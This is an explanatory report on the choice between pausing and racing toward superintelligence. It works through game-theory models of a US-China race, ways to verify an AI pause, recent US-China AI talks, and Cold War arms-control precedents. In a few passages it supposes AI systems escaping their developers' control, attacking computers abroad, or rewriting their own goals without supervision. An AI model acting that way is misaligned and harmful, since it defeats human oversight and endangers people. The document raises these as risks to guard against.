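Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to pause or race. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is what the outcome is worth to the United States, and the second is what it is worth to China. The numbers are invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

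If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though a joint pause would have given them 3 each.

Most critics of a moratorium have this game in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence and warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

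The trust game differs only in what a country gains by racing alone, which here is 2 instead of 5.

| Trust game | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each country now does best by making the same choice as the other. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to pause. If pausing alone were a disaster worth −4 instead of 0, the United States would need to think China was more than 83% likely to pause. So two governments that both want a pause can still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

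### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

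How far the teams cut their precautions depends partly on how much they fear losing. In one example, two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, both choose precautions of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Cutting precautions further would make victory more likely, but not by enough to justify the extra danger.

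Suppose both teams know exactly who is ahead and by how much. The team that is behind will cut its precautions if this lets it overtake, so the leader has to cut its own until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. This limits the leader's precautions to the size of its lead. A lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, and the average over all possible leads is about 67%. The effect of information would be even larger if capabilities could vary between 0 and 2. Two ignorant teams would then take full precautions, while two fully informed teams would have about a 42% chance of disaster.

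More competitors also make the race more dangerous when capabilities vary little. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, increasing the number of ignorant teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against inspections and against Kreps, who wants rivals to see more of each other's progress. The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so they can use information only to decide how recklessly to race. A pause requires information about what a rival is doing, which is different from how capable it is. An inspector could report that China had kept to a limit on training without revealing how good Chinese algorithms were. In practice, though, an inspector who sees enough to judge compliance will often learn something about capability too.

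### The case that the race is a trust game

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that racing greatly increases the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so a country that raced alone would be worse off than if both countries had paused.

The more power superintelligence would give the winner of a race, the more reason its rival has to attack before it is built. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive, but it depends on what leaders believe. A president who expects superintelligence to bring dominance, and who considers loss of control a fantasy, may put the payoff from racing alone at 5. If China's leaders can see that he thinks this, they should expect him to race and should race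 themselves, even if they would prefer a joint pause. The situation is therefore a trust game only if both governments believe it is.

### When a pause would be in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a selfish state to prefer a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. Racing carries a 15% risk of this, and pausing carries none.

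As a simplified illustration, suppose a state is certain to win if it races while its rival pauses, and a joint pause gives each state an even chance of eventually building superintelligence first. If W is 1, the joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3. If W is 0.7, a safe loss is worth 0.3, so the joint pause is worth 0.65 and racing alone is better only if C is below about 1.3. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below the threshold for their value of W. When C is higher, they are in a trust game, because each should still race if it expects the other to.

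When W is 1, C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing safely to a rival. Most people would consider human extinction far more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. But a leader who thought living under a rival's domination was almost as bad as extinction would have a C close to zero and would race.

The full model drops the assumption that racing guarantees victory. It has four main variables:

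| Variable | What it measures | What happens when it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth | The leader becomes more willing to pause, and the follower less |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much better it is to win than to lose safely | Both become less willing to pause |
| Cost of losing control (C) | How bad a catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning | Both become more willing to pause |
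| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How unsure the states are that greater capability will bring victory | Both usually become more willing to pause |

If its rival is pausing, a state should pause too when C is at least

W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / r − 1.

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, r is the 15% risk from racing, and B is r divided by σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing against a pausing rival. If its rival is racing, the state should pause only when C is at least

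W × L × (1 − r) × (e^B − 1) / r − 1.

For two equally capable states, L is 0.5 and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses when C is above | Pause even if the rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

There are four possible outcomes. When C is very high, both states pause, which Roussel and colleagues call "Safe Harmony". When C is low, both race even if they know how badly this could end ("Preemption"). In between, equally matched states are in a trust game. In the first row of the table, this range runs from 1.6 to 8.9, so diplomacy could decide the outcome across a wide range of values.

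The fourth outcome, "Subversion", occurs when one state is far ahead. Suppose W is 1, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. If C is 2, the follower does better by racing, but the leader still does better by pausing. The same is true for any C between about 1 and 3.7.

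This result suggests that export controls have a drawback for supporters of a pause. By widening the American lead, they could make it safer for the United States to slow down but give China more reason to carry on.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 15% risk is the weakest number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. In another survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. None of these surveys covered how much more dangerous racing would be than pausing, so 15% is a guess informed by answers to related questions.

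The result depends heavily on the guess about risk. In the simplified illustration with W at 1, racing would be worthwhile for any C below 9 if the risk were 5%, but only for C below about 0.7 if it were 30%. The full model is less sensitive to risk because a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed. For equal states with uncertainty at 0.1, the threshold for C falls only from 2.9 to 0.6 over the same range of risk.

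The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe. If superintelligence built after a pause still had a 5% chance of escaping control, the threshold in the simplified illustration would rise from 2.3 to 3.75. A pause would be as attractive as it is in the model only if researchers made good use of the time.

Limiting the game to two players is reasonable for now, since the United States and China have most of the computing power and talent. But Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and each country may not act as a single player. Several American companies compete with each other, politicians facing an election in two years may not act on their country's long-term interest, and a new president could abandon a moratorium that the previous one signed.

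Other simplifications in the model may make a pause look harder than it is. Its states choose only once, whereas real governments could start with a short pause, watch each other and restart if someone cheated. The model also leaves out the option Amodei proposes, slowing down while taking more care, which Roussel and colleagues think would be rational under some conditions.

They also argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. The next month 28 countries signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic risks, and several then set up AI safety institutes. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute,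 and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The trend is less clear than this evidence suggests. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But concern inside the industry was growing. Days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

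### What inspectors could count

Good verification could remove the incentive to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, a country gets 5 for cheating and 3 for keeping to the pause. If the rival starts racing too as soon as inspectors catch the cheating, the cheat gets only 1. Cheating then yields less on average than keeping to the pause, provided the chance of being caught is above 50%. But inspectors have to catch it early, because the threat to resume racing is worthless once a secret project has produced a decisive weapon.

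Inspectors could start by looking for large data centres. A site with 100,000 advanced AI chips might use about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and electricity companies have records of the demand. This evidence helps inspectors find a site, but it doesn't show what the computers there are doing.

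They could then count the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so tracking them from the factory is much easier than searching for them later. American export controls already require some of this tracking, with mixed results. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba was also training its next model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek was reportedly using chips from Huawei. As Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips, American sales records will cover fewer of the chips in China, and a reliable count will need China's cooperation.

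Counting the chips lets inspectors do compute accounting, which means comparing how much computing a site could have done with what its owner says it did. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, can do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Its owner would declare how much went to training, to serving customers and to other work, and the total should match. Even a 10% gap would need an explanation, because it would amount to 3 × 10^25 operations, more than outside estimates of what it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

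Owners could also lie about what the chips did. Inspectors might check the logs and repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Companies and armies would resist giving them the necessary access to valuable models and data, especially at sites used for both civilian and military work.

Nobody can count improvements in algorithms, and these improvements make smaller training runs more dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2019. If that continues, a model that now needs 100,000 chips will need about 6,400 in three years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites, and the parties to the agreement would have to lower the limit on training every year or so.

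### Chips that check themselves

Inspectors would need less access to data centres if the chips could show that their owners had followed the rules. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie set out in *Part III* how governments could use "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for this purpose. *Part III* is the last report in a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would have a second processor in a sealed case that could reliably report what the chip had done. The processor could also block work that broke the rules and disable the chip if someone tried to open the case.

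A processor of this kind could confirm that a training run was below an agreed limit without revealing the model or the data. This would partly avoid the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*, because each side could learn that its rival was complying without learning how advanced that rival was.

Rivals would first have to trust the design. Companies already sell security chips and tamper-resistant cases, but designed them to stop thieves and hackers, not intelligence agencies with huge budgets. A government might also suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design, as some have suspected the US National Security Agency of doing with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the countries could design a new system together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each side, and shut down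 if they disagreed. Both sides would still need to trust the case around the processors.

They would then have to watch the factories. Inspectors from both sides would be on site, independent laboratories would test randomly chosen chips, and the finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging. Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If a country tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. If it tampered with 100, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling at that rate would protect fairly well against a large secret training run, but a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a finished model.

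Millions of existing chips would have no guarantee processor. The countries would have to register these, limit their use or wait for them to become obsolete, and look for any that went missing. Aarne and Petrie expect that some people would always have small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could still control the most powerful models. Intelligence agencies would search for violations, much as they already do for nuclear weapons programmes.

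| Method | What it can check | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Already available |
| Export licences and sales records | Who bought advanced American chips | In use, but weakened by smuggling |
| International register of chips and factories | Whether any advanced chips are missing | Only proposed |
| Compute accounting and inspections | Whether declared uses match a site's capacity | No international system for AI |
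| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Some components exist, but not an internationally trusted system |

A short pause could begin with existing methods, since neither country could build and power a huge new data centre unnoticed within a few months. It would be harder to stop the secret use of existing data centres. A pause lasting many years would also need the proposed methods. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could develop fairly quickly but a very reliable one would take time, so governments that might want a long pause later have a reason to start work on the technology now.

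### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the two governments discussed the subject again as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

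At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and promised another exchange "by November" where Beijing promised one "in November".

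An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country. It would help only if the government receiving the warning believed it. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue is also supposed to cover how to test advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would give the two governments some common ways to judge which systems are dangerous, which would be useful in a later agreement. But neither measure limits what either country may build.

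After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the less specific Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

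Chinese proposals mostly concern the rules for AI, not its speed. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, and that it said in September it was ready to continue talking to the United States. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking and trained on sensitive data, according to A News.

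At a forum in Hong Kong, prominent Chinese experts rejected American calls for an AI slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to improve itself, but he also preferred supervision to a slowdown.

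These views make an early agreement on a general pause unlikely. They are more compatible with a ban on AI systems that rewrite their own goals or improve themselves without supervision, which would overlap with the laws Amodei wants. But such a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because inspectors cannot tell from the size of a data centre whether the AI inside is redesigning itself.

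Preparations for the next round of the dialogue continued after Washington tightened its chip controls in November. The two sides scheduled the round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there is no confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

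## What earlier decisions to race or hold back show

Four American decisions between 1941 and 1972 resemble the choice over AI. The United States raced to build the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb, gave up biological weapons, and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences while both countries went on adding warheads to their missiles. Historians can compare what American leaders believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. Soviet records are much thinner, so claims about how Soviet leaders would have responded to a different American choice are mostly informed guesses.

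### The race against a German bomb

Most of the scientists who called for an American atomic bomb project, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, did so mainly because they feared a Nazi bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work and was assuming that German physicists knew as much as he did.

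At about the same time, Germany decided against a crash programme because its officials thought that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one during the war. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not a serious threat, but General Leslie Groves, who led the American project, was unwilling to rely on an absence of evidence. In November 1944, an American team following the Allied armies through Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

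The project continued anyway, and in August 1945 the United States used its first bombs against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory after it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project.

A decision based on a false belief can still be reasonable. Suppose a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been 20 times as bad as all the harm that came from the United States building it first. Starting the project was then worthwhile if there was more than a 5% chance that Germany would otherwise build the bomb first, provided that an American bomb would remove the danger. Probably no one in 1942 could have been confident that the chance was lower. By the end of 1944 it was clearly lower, so fear of Germany could no longer justify finishing the project.

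If the United States had held back, Germany would still have had no bomb, and nuclear weapons would probably have arrived some years later. The Soviet Union might then have built the first one, but with less help. The American race against Germany sped up the Soviet program because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets many of the American secrets.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force had expected this in 1952, the Army not until 1960 and the Navy not until 1965. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapon would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one and could be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

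The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet attack just as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same promise. They expected that the United States could detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

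President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice. Herbert York (1975), the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. He nevertheless thinks the United States could safely have waited.

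York imagines that the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb but kept improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union ignored this restraint. In August 1953 the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, as it did in reality. That bomb was probably less powerful than the 500-kiloton atomic bomb the United States had tested the year before, so it would not have upset the balance. But it would have shocked the US government into starting a crash programme, with better computers and more political support than in 1950. At the pace of the real programme, the United States would have had a hydrogen bomb by April 1956, and York thinks it might have had one by September 1955.

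Much depends on when the Soviet Union would have tested a full hydrogen bomb. York believes the American test of 1952 showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that they would probably have needed several more years without this clue. His worst plausible case assumes they would have needed no extra time.

| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
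|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 1 to 3 years | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

Being five months behind would have mattered little, because going from a first test to a large stockpile usually takes several years, and the United States could produce weapons faster and had far more atomic bombs. York thinks accepting this small risk would have created some chance, though much less than even, that President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev would have come to power before the bomb existed and agreed not to build it.

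Strauss thought the Soviet Union would never have given the United States time to catch up. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, called this "almost surely nonsense" in The New York Review of Books in 1982. But he also found York's case politically unpersuasive, because a Soviet breakthrough after the United States had held back would have ruined any president. York may also have overestimated the Soviet delay. Soviet scientists later claimed they had bungled their analysis of the fallout from the American test. If so, the test taught them less than York supposed. But his worst case doesn't depend on that delay, so his main conclusion holds.

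Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but should have had a third. Nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore have agreed to ban tests without letting in inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this, but nobody developed the idea for Truman, partly because of secrecy. Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

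A ban on hydrogen bomb tests could have worked only if it had come before the first test. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone that test, but Acheson thought the programme could no longer be stopped. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. Acheson's earlier doubts about the advice of Oppenheimer's committee were reasonable, since Oppenheimer never gave solid grounds for expecting Stalin to follow an American example.

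### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Pentagon had insisted that it needed chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union's, according to Time's *Defense*. The army had just built a usable arsenal after 25 years of work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists anthrax and botulinum toxin among the stocks, along with diseases meant to incapacitate people. But a six-month government review had found no compelling military advantage in these weapons, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal.

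Other countries followed with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in April 1972. According to an article by Milton Leitenberg for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, a British draft had included inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them. The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. In his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation. The programme lasted until at least 1992.

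The United States may have made this worse. From the late 1960s, it fed the Soviet Union false information suggesting that America had a secret biological weapons programme. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in their history of the Soviet programme that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of work on anthrax. But Leitenberg, who had interviewed former Soviet officials, told Congress that the deception had no effect on the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims can be true, because a government already determined to cheat might do so on a larger scale if it thought its rival was cheating too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book's more cautious view that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet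 belief.

If Nixon had kept the US biological weapons, the Soviet Union would have had a better excuse for its own, and there is little reason to think it would have built fewer. The United States would have gained an arsenal that its own experts considered nearly useless. Insisting on inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but Moscow would more likely have refused to sign. The Biological Weapons Convention set a rule for other countries to follow and a standard for condemning violations, but it did very little to protect the United States from the Soviet Union.

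### Limiting missile defences but not warheads

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each superpower two missile defence sites, with 100 interceptors per site. A companion agreement froze the number of missiles for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 long-range missiles on land and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it was ahead in missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, which neither agreement limited.

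Both sides checked compliance from outside, mostly with satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. This worked well for missile defences, which need large radars that are hard to hide. Each side could therefore leave itself open to retaliation without trusting the other's word.

The treaty also removed one of the main reasons for multiple warheads, the need to overwhelm a missile shield. Even with one warhead per missile and all 200 Soviet interceptors working perfectly, more than 850 land-based missiles would have got past them in a full American launch. But both countries went on adding warheads, even though multiple warheads can make a first strike more tempting. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written for officials defending the agreements, acknowledged that the United States had no other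 offensive programme under way. That would have made the multiple-warhead programme hard to give up.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to use multiple warheads to regain nuclear superiority but underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could develop its own, according to *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper. State Department officials had wanted a ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. In *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir excerpt published in Time, Kissinger recalls that some American officials hoped to limit the Soviet Union to 360 land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet total later passed 1,000, which they had considered intolerable in 1974.

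Kissinger came to think that both countries would have been better off without these weapons. He blamed the Soviets for ignoring American hints about a ban, but Michael Krepon, on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), asks why the Americans only hinted at something so important. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, adds that Kissinger ignored a warning from the Senate. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that "missed opportunities can never be proved".

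A ban would have been difficult by 1972 because the United States had already tested the weapons and begun deploying them, while the Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested its own. A ban on further tests would have preserved the American lead, so Moscow would probably have demanded that the United States remove its new warheads. Satellites could not have verified the removal because they could not count the warheads inside a missile. The best time for a ban was before American testing began in 1968. The limits on defences lasted until 2002, when the United States left the treaty to build a national missile shield.

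### Errors, inspections and momentum

American leaders overestimated the German bomb project and underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb and multiple warheads. In the late 1950s they feared a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles when there was none. The Bulletin argues that their response to this "missile gap" hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their objections were sidelined.

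Always assuming either the worst or the best about a rival would therefore have been a poor rule. Scientists predicted better when they could estimate how long the work would take. At the end of the Second World War, most American atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years of the first American test, and it came after four years and six weeks. They could not have predicted from physics alone whether a government would decide to build a bomb.

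Verification made a large difference, but only where outsiders could observe the activity. Satellites could watch missile defence radars, and instruments outside a country could detect a hydrogen bomb test, but a biological weapons laboratory could look like a vaccine factory from outside. An AI agreement would cover both kinds of activity, since data centres are visible but algorithms are hidden.

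Programmes also became harder to stop as they progressed. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear that had started it was gone, and by 1952 Acheson could see no way to delay the hydrogen bomb test. The American biological programme was an exception. Nixon stopped it just as it was succeeding, because the army had never shown that the weapons would be of much use. Unilateral restraint was easiest when a government had little to lose, so it is weak evidence that a government would give up something it considered decisive.

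### How AI and biotechnology differ

The General Advisory Committee knew of no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb, whereas AI earns companies billions of dollars and could help cure diseases, so holding back AI would mean giving up far more. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without giving up vaccines or antibiotics. A modern ban on a few dangerous organisms could be similarly narrow, but a pause on all advanced biotechnology would also block beneficial work.

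**Private ownership.** Truman and Nixon made decisions about government programmes. A president who wanted to stop AI development today would have to restrain several competing companies and deal with their investors, customers and staff. But companies publish and sell much of what they develop, so a debate about AI is unlikely to be as secret as the 1949 debate about the hydrogen bomb.

York could dismiss a five-month Soviet lead because building a stockpile took years. A company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of computers in far less time. If AI also sped up its own development, five months could matter much more than they did in 1955. If AI shifts power slowly, York's reasoning still applies. Genetic enhancement would leave even more time to respond than the hydrogen bomb did.

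A hydrogen bomb cannot explode or copy itself by its own choice, so its owner could win the race and then keep the weapon in storage. But the winner of an AI race might be unable to control what it had built, and an engineered disease could also escape its maker's control. This danger makes restraint more valuable than it was with the hydrogen bomb, even if a rival does not hold back.

### What each decision supports

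The race against Germany fairly strongly supports starting an insurance programme when a dangerous rival might be close to a decisive weapon. It also supports Rendall and colleagues' warning against assuming that China is racing. It gives people who want to speed up AI a reason to say in advance what evidence would make them stop. But almost nobody at Los Alamos stopped, so the case offers no reassurance that they would.

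York's account of the hydrogen bomb is good evidence against the claim that any delay lets a rival win. But it supports waiting by a country that has a large arsenal, continues its research and has a good chance of detecting its rival's progress. Amodei's proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead allows fits these conditions better than a long unilateral pause. Bundy's example of a test ban that never happened supports seeking agreement before the decisive experiment, although nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted one.

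Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons strengthens the case for giving up research that has little military or commercial value, such as mirror life, but it provides very little support for a unilateral halt to AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated for nearly two decades, which shows that relying on an AI treaty without inspections would be a serious risk.

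The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives the most support to limits that rivals can check from outside. It also lends some plausibility to the part of MAIM in which both sides agree to remain vulnerable, though it preserved the threat of retaliation without inviting anyone to attack first. The warheads give supporters of a pause reason to worry about what an agreement leaves out. A limit on training runs could similarly push developers to work harder on algorithms.
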